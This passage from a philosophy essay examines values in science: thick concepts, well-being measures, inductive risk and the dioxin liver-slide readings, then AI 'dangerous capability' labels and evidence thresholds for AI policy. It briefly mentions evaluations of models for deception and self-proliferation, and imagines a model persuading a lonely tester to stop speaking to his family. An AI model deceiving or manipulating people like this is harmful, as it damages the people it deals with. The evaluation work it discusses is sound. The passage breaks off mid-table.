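Putnam also argued against the dichotomy from how scientists choose theories, an argument that doesn't depend on thick moral words. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory of gravity over a rival by Alfred North Whitehead about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them. They relied on judgments of simplicity, coherence and plausibility, which are epistemic values. Scientists can't check these standards from outside. *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"* (Faerna, 2008) explains Putnam's point that scientists believe their standards lead to correct descriptions of the world because the descriptions pass those same standards.

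Physicists can need values without needing moral ones, just as cooks need liquids but not petrol. Two physicists who disagree about capital punishment can agree that Einstein's theory is the more plausible one, and neither has to settle the moral question to do physics. Putnam also distinguished moral values from those used to judge theories. Faerna, who accepts the entanglement of facts and values, warns that it would be "fatally misleading" to ignore the difference between these two kinds of value. People have different purposes when they investigate the world than when they decide how to act.

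Like the earlier comparison of the engineer's forecast with her recommendation, the argument does undermine the idea that moral claims are mere opinion because observation alone can't establish them. Observation alone didn't establish that physicists should prefer Einstein's theory to Whitehead's either.

Words for tools and buildings involve a third sort of value. Nubiola discusses the philosopher Christopher Hookway's observation that even "lamp" involves evaluation, since a person who could not judge how well things give light would not know what to call a lamp. Similarly, an engineer has to know what dams are for to use the word "failure", because a dam fails when it no longer does what people built it to do. The farmer and the engineer can share this standard of function while they disagree about the evacuation. But they need other values to decide whether a leak that ruins one field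 is bad enough to count as a failure.

### Mixed claims

Scientists write "health", "unemployment", "poverty" and "well-being" far more often than "cruel". In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation *mixed* if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment about what that variable is. (A prudential judgment is one about what is good for a person.) "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. A researcher can test it with surveys and measurements of stress hormones, but first she has to decide what counts as a life going well.

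Psychologists define well-being in three main ways. Some identify it with happiness, meaning more positive emotions than negative ones. Others identify it with satisfaction, a person's own judgment of her life as a whole, and others with flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice of definition can change the results. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton whose title states the finding: *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. If an official asks whether higher incomes make people better off, a researcher who measures satisfaction will say yes and one who measures emotions will say no, although both may have calculated correctly.

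A definition can also rule out a finding in advance. Researchers who define well-being as life satisfaction cannot find that a man who complains about everything is doing well, and those who define it by emotions cannot find that a tormented artist is doing well, even if her life is going well by her own standards.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses "thick concept" more loosely than Williams did. On her definition, a concept is thick if facts guide its application, it licenses conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values guide which things it covers. In *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, Lewens (2025) compares this definition with Alexandrova's and points out that a term can satisfy both while its own content is entirely descriptive.

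### Counting deaths and measuring weight

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Public Health England, the agency that compiled the daily figures, counted anyone who died at any time after a positive test as a COVID-19 death. A woman who tested positive in March, recovered and died in a car crash in July would have been included. In August 2020 the agency switched to counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which lowered the official UK total by more than 5,000. The new rule left out a patient who died of the virus in intensive care 35 days after testing positive.

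Both rules are descriptive, since a clerk who has the date of each test and each death can apply either one without making a value judgment. But the agency had to choose one, and its director of health improvement, John Newton, said that it had originally picked the broad rule "to avoid underestimating deaths caused by the virus". Lewens takes this to be a judgment about consequences, that overcounting deaths was better for health policy than undercounting them. A statistician who cared only about accuracy would have wanted the rule with the smallest error in either direction.

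The usual definition of obesity has the same structure. A person's *body mass index* is her weight in kilograms divided by the square of her height in metres, and researchers classify adults with an index above 30 as obese. For a person 1.75 metres tall, that means a weight above about 92 kilograms. Applying the definition takes only arithmetic, and a heavily muscled rugby player with an index above 30 counts as obese.

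Setting the line at 30 takes a value judgment and facts about risk, not arithmetic alone. Lewens quotes an expert group of the World Health Organization, which wrote in 2004 that a cut-off should identify people at high risk of "an undesirable health state" that warrants intervention. The words "undesirable" and "warrants" express value judgments. The same group found that many people in Asian populations run a high risk of diabetes and heart disease at a lower index. It kept the international cut-offs but suggested lower points at which health services in those populations might act. Its members still thought diabetes was bad, but they had learned that the danger begins at different points for different people.

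People with opposed values can apply the terms "COVID-19 death" and "obese" and get the same answer, even though values are part of why the terms were defined as they were. As Lewens says, once the definition is fixed, the claim that there were thirty COVID-19 deaths in a month needs no ethical support. McDowell's outsider could easily apply that definition. "Cruel" is different, because people who disagree about which harms are evils will count different acts as cruel.

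A precise definition helps defend the strict division, since a scientist can state a finding about obesity without endorsing the judgment behind the BMI cutoff of 30. But it doesn't change what the word means to people who don't know the definition. Many who heard the daily COVID-19 death figure took it as the number of people the virus had killed, which neither counting rule measures. And "obese" still carries contempt outside the clinic.

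### Restating the claim

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed keeping evaluations out of findings, even where the term is as contested as "well-being", by distinguishing *appraising* from *estimating*. A doctor estimates when she compares a patient's red blood cells with a standard and reports that he is anaemic. She appraises if she adds that anaemia is a bad condition to be in. Alexandrova shows how one might apply this distinction to a mixed claim. A psychologist would replace "Happiness is not always conducive to well-being" with the statement that if well-being means functioning well in most areas of life and over the long term, happiness can get in its way. A reader who rejects that definition can still accept the whole sentence, because the psychologist has not endorsed it.

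Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose what goes after the "if". Researchers could use the community's own notion of well-being, but communities disagree. They could test every notion, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but in her view such choices also arise during the research. A researcher who studies divorce has to decide whether to interview people for a few weeks or several years. She may stop after recording the shock if she regards divorce purely as a loss, but she will want to know how people are coping long afterwards if she thinks it can also be a change for the better. Alexandrova adds that scientists learn about values from their work and that it would be wasteful to ignore what they know. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to see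 attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions had done to orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends Nagel against most of these objections. He argues that researchers can adopt the majority's notion of well-being, or report how many people hold each notion. They can also choose a definition for the sake of thoroughness, because nobody has studied it yet. If outsiders choose the definitions, they can ask the scientists for advice, and would be doing their job badly if they didn't. Peters also questions whether mixed claims make science value-laden, since choosing a definition can be seen as a step before science starts, though he admits that any decision about what to call "science" rests on a value judgment.

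Peters is right that the conditional claim is free of the disputed judgment, which is what matters to someone who wants to state a finding that opponents can share. His suggestion about where science starts matters less, because an official who relies on a finding about well-being needs to know which definition the researchers used, whether or not choosing it counts as part of science. His reply also doesn't answer Alexandrova's divorce example. Researchers can easily put one definition after an "if", but it is much harder for them to list every later decision that depended on it, and readers can only allow for the decisions that appear in the report.

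### Three rules and their limits

Alexandrova thinks that scientists should keep mixed claims and guard against two dangers. She calls them *imposition*, where researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, and *inattention*, where they fail to notice that they have made a value judgment. For inattention she reports a remark by an economist at the British Treasury, who told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alexandrova proposes three rules:

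1. **State the value judgments** in the methods and measures. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as "In this study we assume that well-being consists in a favourable balance of emotions." Researchers should also acknowledge the alternatives.
2. **Check whether the finding holds on the other definitions.** If children who grow up in certain conditions do better on every major account of well-being, nobody needs to settle which account is right.
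3. **Consult the people concerned** if it does not hold. The group should include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people those results will affect.

The British statistics office came close to the consultation she wants between 2010 and 2012, when it published a draft set of measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. Its final list combined subjective measures such as life satisfaction with objective ones such as life expectancy.

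Peters objects that these rules may be unnecessary. A scientist who writes "if well-being is life satisfaction" in her conclusion has already avoided inattention, and she has imposed nothing, because she doesn't claim that her definition is the right one. Her conclusion itself imposes nothing, but if a government considers only studies that use her definition, people who understand well-being differently will live under policies built on a view they reject. Peters grants that one could criticise this arrangement morally but denies that it would make the science less objective.

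Alexandrova's own objection to Nagel also applies to the second rule. She said that researchers cannot test every theory of well-being and must judge which are plausible. Her own check also involves a selection, since it covers only the major theories that a contemporary Western community entertains. The check still helps, because a finding that holds on three definitions will satisfy more people than a finding that holds on one.

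Consultation is the most demanding of the rules, and Alexandrova says it would be expensive and might not work. Consultation can give a definition some legitimacy without showing that the definition is correct. The majority could still impose its view on a religious minority after listening to it. A long list of measures does not always avoid a choice either. The statistics office reduced disagreement by including nearly everything, but if incomes and satisfaction rise while emotions stay the same, someone has to decide whether the nation is doing better.

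### "Safe" and "dangerous capability"

People who write about AI use "safe" much as the inspector uses "cruel". William Lowrance, in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), held that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. He treated the size of a risk as something to measure, and its acceptability as a personal and social judgment. Elstein and Hurka's account of justice fits the word well. "Safe" specifies the relevant consideration, the chance of harm, but leaves open how large a chance is too large.

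"Dangerous capability" is closer to their account of courage, since its description includes an evaluation. An AI system has a dangerous capability if it can do something that could cause serious harm, and someone has to judge which outcomes are harms and which are serious. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cyber-security skills, self-proliferation (the ability to spread and sustain themselves) and reasoning about themselves. They found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Whether a model completed a given task is an empirical matter, but choosing those four areas and leaving out, say, the ability to do a clerk's job for less money required a judgment about what is worth fearing.

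A reader can test such words by replacing them with the measurement behind them. Suppose a company reports, "The model is safe to release." It could instead have written, "Twenty chemists made 1,000 attempts to get complete instructions for a nerve agent from the model, and succeeded three times." A campaigner and an investor can both accept the second sentence. They may still disagree about whether three successes are too many, but they will both know that this is the disagreement. The longer sentence also shows how little the company tested, since it doesn't mention computer viruses or what a patient amateur could do in a year. Hubinger's assurance that current models pose a low risk would be clearer if "low" were replaced in the same way, because two people could agree about everything those models can do and disagree about what counts as "low". A phrase like "existential catastrophe"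 is harder to replace, because its definitions differ over which futures would count as one.

The company might prefer to keep the word "safe" and define it as fewer than five successes in 1,000 attempts. The claim would then be as descriptive as a body mass index. But few readers would look up the definition, and most would still understand "safe" in the ordinary sense and relax. "The model passed our nerve-agent test" has the same factual content and is less likely to mislead them.

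Replacing the word "dangerous" with a measurement does lose something. A legislator who reads about three successes in 1,000 may have no idea whether to worry, and the chemists who ran the test are better placed to tell her than almost anyone. Measurements also leave out circumstances that the word "dangerous" takes into account. "The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software" describes a skill that a hospital's security team would want. Whether that skill is dangerous depends on who else can use it and how quickly the hospital can repair the flaws. A report that gave only the measurement would be neutral, but it might fail to warn people who need a warning.

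The loss is more serious in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose that during the nerve-agent test a model persuades a lonely tester to stop speaking to his family. The test does not measure this, so a colleague who records only successes and failures will write nothing down. Someone who understands why people care about danger will recognise that this is dangerous, just as the villager could judge the doctor's remark without finding it on a list. Testers therefore need the word "dangerous" when they decide what to look for, even if they leave it out of their reports.

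## How much evidence is enough

Suppose the engineer has defined "failure" precisely and kept loaded words out of her report. She still has to decide when she has enough evidence to write "This dam will fail" or "This dam will hold", since no measurement can make her certain of either. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that she can't decide this without a moral judgment. ("Qua" means "in the role of".)

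### Rudner's argument

Critics of value-free science had usually pointed out that scientists need values to choose a topic and are only human. Rudner thought these attacks too weak, since the value-free ideal covers only the step from evidence to conclusion. His own argument is about that step:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
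3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner illustrated premise 4 with two factory inspections. An inspector checking a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand very strong evidence before passing it. An inspector of belt buckles can settle for a small sample, because a faulty buckle does little harm. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

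The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on evidence that does not settle it. On this argument, values can give the drug inspector a reason to test more samples, but they are not evidence. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) criticises the argument for limiting values to this role, since defenders of the value-free ideal also hold that moral and political values never help determine what the evidence is.

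### The threshold

Decision theory makes premise 4 exact. Suppose the authorities must act as if the dam will either fail within ten years or hold. It is a *false alarm* if they clear the valley below a dam that would have held, and a *miss* if they leave people below a dam that fails. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss, and p the probability that the dam fails.

- If the authorities clear the valley, they are wrong only if the dam would have held, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F.
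- If they leave people there, they are wrong only if the dam fails. The expected cost of error is p × M.

Clearing the valley is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and so:

**p > F / (F + M)**

F and M each measure how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in the same circumstances. A flood would destroy the houses whether or not anybody had left, so M includes only the people who drown. F includes the homes that residents gave up when no flood came.

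If the authorities consider these losses equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and they should clear the valley only if the dam is more likely to fail than to hold. If they consider a miss 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, which equals the engineer's estimate, so they would have no reason to prefer either choice. An official who considers a miss 99 times as bad has a threshold of 1% and should want the valley cleared at once. The farmer may think the drownings would be only four times as bad as the loss of every farm in the valley, which gives him a threshold of 20%. After the inspector finds seepage and the estimate rises to 17%, the authorities with the 5% threshold should clear the valley, but the farmer still has reason to stay.

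The formula assumes that people want to minimize expected loss, which is a value judgment. Someone determined to avoid the worst outcome, almost no matter what they had to give up, would reject that assumption.

Rudner applied his argument to statistical tests. A toxicologist who compares dosed rats with undosed ones has to choose a *significance level* before she reports an effect. At the 5% level, she will report an effect in about five of every hundred experiments on chemicals that do nothing. A stricter level produces fewer of these false positives but more false negatives, where she misses a real effect. (The 5% is not the probability that the chemical is harmless, so it is not a value of F/(F+M), but choosing it involves the same trade-off.) Only a better experiment reduces both errors at once, and that can be expensive. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, puts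 the cost of a two-year cancer study on 200 rats at about $3 million.

### The rat livers

Rudner and Hempel wrote about the final decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists take the same kind of risk much earlier, when they record their data. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave female rats dioxin daily for two years, then examined slices of the rats' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

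The pathologist Robert Squire re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990, at the paper industry's request, a contractor assembled a team of seven pathologists to examine them again. The table shows how many rats had liver tumours, benign or malignant, according to each reading.

| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
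|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

On all three readings, the two higher doses caused tumours, since the difference from the undosed rats is statistically significant each time. But the counts differ. At 10 nanograms, Squire found three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 team did. At the highest dose, the number of rats with malignant tumours was 11 in the 1978 reading and 4 in the 1990 reading.

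The sponsors' interests do not explain the teams' counts well. Dow's own toxicologists found more than twice as many affected rats at 10 nanograms as the paper industry's reviewers did. The 1990 team also used newer criteria for classifying liver abnormalities. Even with those criteria, the seven disagreed on some slides and settled them by majority vote, describing four votes out of seven as a consensus. The counts do establish that many slides were borderline, which is enough for Douglas's argument.

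Pathologists have to classify each borderline slide as healthy or as showing a tumour. If they count all of these slides as healthy, they will miss some real tumours, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. If they count them all as tumours, factories may pay for controls that protect nobody. Such errors have practical consequences, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them when deciding how to treat doubtful cases, but she does not claim that the three teams did so.

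One remedy is to hide from the pathologists which slides came from dosed rats, so that they can't find tumours only where they hope to. If they then misjudge borderline slides, they will do so in every group, and the difference between the groups will stay about the same. Hiding the doses works less well if the borderline slides all come from one group, and here most of them came from the two higher doses. Those livers also showed visible signs of poisoning, so an experienced pathologist could guess the dose.

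Scientists then had to decide what the counts meant for lower doses. Rats given 1 nanogram did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, which might mean there is a safe dose, below which dioxin causes no cancer. Nearly all the livers with tumours at the higher doses also showed poisoning, which supports the idea of a safe dose because the tumours may have grown as the damaged livers replaced dead cells. But the study could easily have missed a small effect. An extra risk of 1% would cause an average of half an additional case among 50 rats, but tens of thousands in a country of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

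Douglas acknowledges that a scientist need not consider the consequences of error when she is almost certain, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside her field, as in research on beams of atoms. Scientists may also be able to avoid weighing those consequences by reporting their uncertainty. The 1990 team could have reported how many liver slides all seven members called tumours and how many they disagreed on, and left regulators to decide what to do about the doubtful ones.

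### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956) defended a general form of that proposal in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejecting Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence, rather than accept or reject it, and leave everyone else to act on that probability according to their own values.

He imagined a doctor and a vet who want to use the same batch of polio vaccine, the doctor on children and the vet on pet monkeys. To put numbers on the example, suppose that tests leave a 2% chance that the batch contains live virus. The doctor considers infecting children 999 times worse than throwing away a good batch, so she will accept at most a 0.1% risk and discards it. The vet considers infecting monkeys 19 times worse than the waste, so he will accept up to a 5% risk and uses it. A scientist's single verdict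 that the batch is clean or contaminated would be wrong for one of them. A scientific law is relevant to so many different decisions that nobody could say how bad a mistake about it would be.

Another reason to keep the consequences of an error out of the probability is that people may otherwise count them twice. Suppose the engineer believes the dam has a 5% chance of failing but writes 10% because drowning is so terrible. The mayor has already allowed for that by setting his threshold for evacuation at 8%. He clears the valley, although by his own values he should have left the residents alone, as he would have done if she had reported 5%.

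In 1953, Rudner had already anticipated the reply that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting any. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when the hypotheses are about probabilities.

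Jeffrey's answer is right as an account of belief. An engineer can believe to degree 0.05 that a dam will fail without accepting a further hypothesis about her degree of belief, just as she can be hungry without concluding anything about her hunger. But others can't use her belief until she writes it down, and she may then hesitate between 4% and 6%, or wonder whether to take one more core sample before she signs. Rudner's rejoinder therefore has some force against published reports, though less than his original argument. Her hesitation between 4% and 6% matters only to people whose thresholds lie in that range, whereas a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" would matter to everyone who relies on the report.

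Jeffrey admitted that his proposal looks little like science as people know it. Physics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations without a probability beside them. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis, and that Rudner's objection was among the most serious problems for such a theory.

### From belief to report

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agreed with critics that Rudner's original argument had failed but tried to rescue its conclusion. Scientists who advise governments have to report their beliefs in a prescribed form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for instance, has its authors use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A climate scientist may think a probability lies somewhere between 85% and 95%. Writing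 "very likely" may then overstate the danger, while "likely" may understate it. Steele holds that the scientist has to judge which mistake would be worse.

The dam engineer would have the same trouble with a form that offers "1% to 5%" and "5% to 20%". An empty box would only partly solve the problem, because her opinion is probably vaguer than any figure she could write in it. She could write a range, but then she would have to decide where it ends.

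The scientist can choose a box without making a moral judgment of the kind that would refute the value-free ideal. She could tick the box that contains her best single guess, follow a rule that her profession adopted for consistency, or even toss a coin. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that a scientist who rolls a die to settle such a choice has not obviously relied on any particular moral view. Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), reaches a similar conclusion about an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly. But in some cases she *should* make a moral judgment. If ticking the wrong box could lead to a village being flooded, tossing a coin would be irresponsible. This makes Steele's point about responsibility more convincing than her claim that scientists have no alternative.

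Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made a different objection in *Value Judgements and the Estimation of Uncertainty in Climate Modeling* (2010). Climate scientists estimate uncertainty partly by comparing the predictions of several large computer models. Teams have built these models over decades, making each new piece of code work with what was already there. They had to prioritize predicting some quantities, such as average global temperature, over others, such as rainfall, and their priorities partly reflected what people cared about. If they had chosen differently, today's models would produce different predictions and different uncertainty estimates. No one can now list all those choices or correct for their effects.

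The engineer may be in the same position. Her software may have come from a company that developed it for large concrete dams above cities, because cities could pay. If she applies it to an earth dam above some farms, her 5% depends on the company's decision about whose safety to prioritize. She didn't make that decision and may not know about it. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, collects similar cases, including a hospital technician who follows a standard procedure without knowing how its designers weighed one kind of error against another. In his view, the values in such results belong to institutions or to people in the past. He borrows Per Wikman-Svahn's term *value inertia* for the way old trade-offs persist in methods and instruments, sometimes exposing people to risks they would refuse if they were told about them.

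Biddle and Winsberg show that past values can affect a present estimate, but this is different from wishful thinking. A team that cares about rainfall will usually build a model that predicts rainfall more accurately, but that doesn't mean the model will predict more rain. Programmers also choose what to add next for reasons that have little to do with anyone's values, such as how easy a process is to code or how fast the computer is. An estimate with this history can still be the best available. It may be less reliable for farms than for cities, and the engineer can say so in her report.

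According to *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, scientists can follow Jeffrey's advice when their choice of method adds little further uncertainty and when nobody is likely to misuse or misunderstand the probabilities they report. The chapter argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. A factory that has tested a million buckles by the same method probably meets them. Forecasts of human extinction are even further from meeting them than climate science is.

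### Hedging beyond doubt

Betz thinks that defenders of value-free science concede too much when they assume that a scientist has to give a probability. She can weaken her claim in other ways until the remaining doubt is too small to matter. He lists several methods, and the pathologists or the engineer could have used any of them:

- **Give a range.** "Between 9 and 27 of the 50 rats had tumours, depending on who read the slides."
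- **Use more than one model.** "The dam holds in four of our five simulations."
- **State a possibility.** "It is possible that dioxin has no safe dose."
- **Make the assumption explicit.** "If doubtful slides count as tumours, the dose caused cancer in about half the rats."

Scientists are never strictly certain, even of hedged claims. Betz replies that a scientist can hedge a claim until it is as certain as the statements people take for granted in every decision, such as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia". Nobody weighs the consequences of being wrong about whether coal burns, so she doesn't need to weigh them for her hedged claim either.

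In *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, Ward and Creel (2024) doubt that many useful claims can meet this standard. To make a climate forecast as certain as the claim that coal burns, a scientist might have to predict only that the average surface temperature will change by between −5 °C and 15 °C over the next century. Statements about what is merely possible are also of little use. In a pandemic, a list of every way a virus might conceivably spread would not help health officials decide whether to close schools or clean door handles. Ward and Creel also report the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's argument that advice tends to become less useful as it becomes more neutral, partly because the qualifications make it too complicated for non-experts to follow.

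The threshold formula shows when a hedge is too wide. Suppose the engineer is virtually certain only that the chance of failure is between 2% and 12%. The official, with a threshold of 1%, knows enough to clear the valley, because the whole range is above his threshold. The farmer, with a threshold of 20%, can stay. The authorities, with a threshold of 5%, have learned almost nothing, because the range includes figures on both sides. A range is useful to people whose thresholds lie outside it, so Betz's method succeeds more often than his critics imply. But it fails when the decision is close, and governments are most likely to consult advisers about close decisions.

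Other critics deny that hedging removes value judgments at all. As Ward and Creel recount, Daniel Hicks objected that calling a claim "beyond reasonable doubt" requires a judgment about which doubts are reasonable, and Daniel Steel pointed out that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible. Betz had offered the IPCC's reports as a working example of careful hedging, but Stephen John replied in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* (2015) that the panel still has to translate scientific claims for its readers.

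Hicks's objection is the least damaging of these. People with very different values all rely on coal to burn, so a scientist who takes that for granted is not imposing her values on anyone. The loss of usefulness is more serious. An engineer who gives an unhelpfully wide range to avoid being wrong protects herself, but if the authorities treat a vague report as a reason to wait, she also makes a miss more likely, and that can harm people too. Betz's advice is best when she can follow it without leaving out what she knows, for instance by giving both the range from 2% to 12% and the 5% she considers most likely, with the evidence for each.

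### Treating a model as dangerous

AI companies have made decisions of this kind in public. OpenAI tests its models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cyber-security for the first time, with a programming model described in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Anthropic had made a similar choice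 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

These decisions make sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm means OpenAI has spent money on safeguards for a harmless model, and some biologists can't get answers to legitimate questions. A miss means the company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, and it helps somebody make a weapon. If OpenAI judged a miss 99 times worse, it should add the safeguards as soon as it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, even if it believes the model is *probably not* dangerous.

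OpenAI also separated acting as if a hypothesis were true from accepting it, which Rudner's first premise combines. It acted as if the model had reached High while saying openly that it had not established this. Jeffrey quoted the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti making the same distinction.

OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks before it classified the model as Critical in cyber-security. On 7 August 2026 it said only that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached that level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level in cyber-security, and two days later it began a limited release.

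Whether someone can rule out a danger depends on a threshold as well as on evidence. No test could bring the chance to zero, so anyone who rules a danger out has decided that some chance is small enough to ignore. A company that thinks the chance is 2% and a company that thinks it is 60% can both truthfully say they cannot rule it out. Taken literally, a policy of acting whenever one can't rule out the worst ignores probability. It resembles the statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey called this rule extremely pessimistic, since it amounts to treating nature as an opponent who is trying to hurt us, though he allowed that it may sometimes be wise.

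Readers also learn less about the model from a precautionary label. "High" now means that the company thinks the model is likely enough to have certain capabilities to justify safeguards, rather than that it has them. That judgment depends on how the company weighs the consequences, so two developers with identical test results could choose different labels. If the label imposes little burden, a cautious company will apply it early. If it meant cancelling the product, F would be far larger and the same company might wait for much better evidence. A legislator therefore needs the test results as well as the label, as with the word "safe".

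The company also has a reason to set the threshold too high, because a false alarm leads to lost sales and delays, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on people outside the company. In these cases OpenAI chose caution, although calling a product dangerously capable could also be a way to advertise it.

### Who has to prove what

In 2025 two groups of researchers disagreed about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that scientific understanding and systematic analysis, not hype, should inform policy. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments which demand too much evidence before they act will systematically neglect some risks. (This is the same Krueger who called for a halt to AI in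 September 2026.)

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research as a way to delay regulation. These calls made it hard to accuse the companies of opposing evidence. The three researchers also argued that the available evidence about AI is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, and harms without precedent leave little evidence until they happen.

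This history shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but the demand may still be reasonable. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence instead of waiting for it. Policy could, for example, encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell likewise wanted the first rules to help people find and study risks, and they listed 15 goals for such rules. The two groups therefore agree about much of what governments should do first.

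They differ more over the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If a government must show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, the company can go ahead in cases of doubt. If the company must show that the model is safe, it has to wait. Neither arrangement is neutral, because the first guards against false alarms and the second against misses. Choosing between them with the threshold formula requires values for F and M.

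The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is available. A company that has to prove its model is safe has a reason to test it, but if the government has to prove danger, the company benefits from skipping tests or withholding results. This is a strong argument for placing some of the burden on developers, who have the models, staff and computers that outsiders often need to do the work. But nobody can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm, and a rule requiring such proof would prohibit every model, including those whose benefits far exceed their risks. Any workable rule has to specify a test that a developer can pass, and whoever writes the test will be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

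Setting the threshold for evidence early can make it less arbitrary. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 open letter by Bommasani and others, proposed matching possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses in advance. Politicians would then have to state their threshold before they knew which company it would affect.

How much evidence is enough also depends on which policy a government is considering. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that an AI disaster would do 99 units of harm, and that a pause in development would prevent it but would do 33 units of harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A government that accepts those figures should order a pause only if it puts the chance of disaster above 25%. Now suppose a rule requiring companies to publish their safety tests would do only 1 unit of harm if it proved unnecessary,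 but would reduce the harm from a disaster by just a third, or 33 units. The threshold for the rule is then about 3%. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% therefore has more than enough evidence for the disclosure rule but far too little for the pause.

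## Direct and indirect roles for values in research

If scientists may consider the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence is enough, it is hard to see what would keep their other wishes out. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who drew attention to the dispute over the dioxin slides, argues that moral and social values may help decide how much evidence a claim needs but may never count as evidence for it. Lewens quotes her summary from *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009): "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." Two pathologists might both record a tumour on the same doubtful slide of a rat's liver, one because missing a cancer would be worse than raising a false alarm, the other because she hopes that dioxin will turn out to cause cancer. Douglas wants to permit the first pathologist's reasoning and forbid the second's.

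Her position lies between the value-free ideal and the view that moral and social values may play any role in assessing evidence as long as they are good values.

### Four combinations

A value plays a *direct role* when it is itself a reason for a choice or conclusion. It plays an *indirect role* when it only helps settle how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of error. Douglas also distinguishes the "internal" work of science, in which researchers classify data, interpret evidence and accept theories, from "external" work such as choosing a topic or deciding what to do with the results. Of the four possible combinations, she rules out only a direct role for values in internal work.

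| | Direct role | Indirect role |
|---|---|---|
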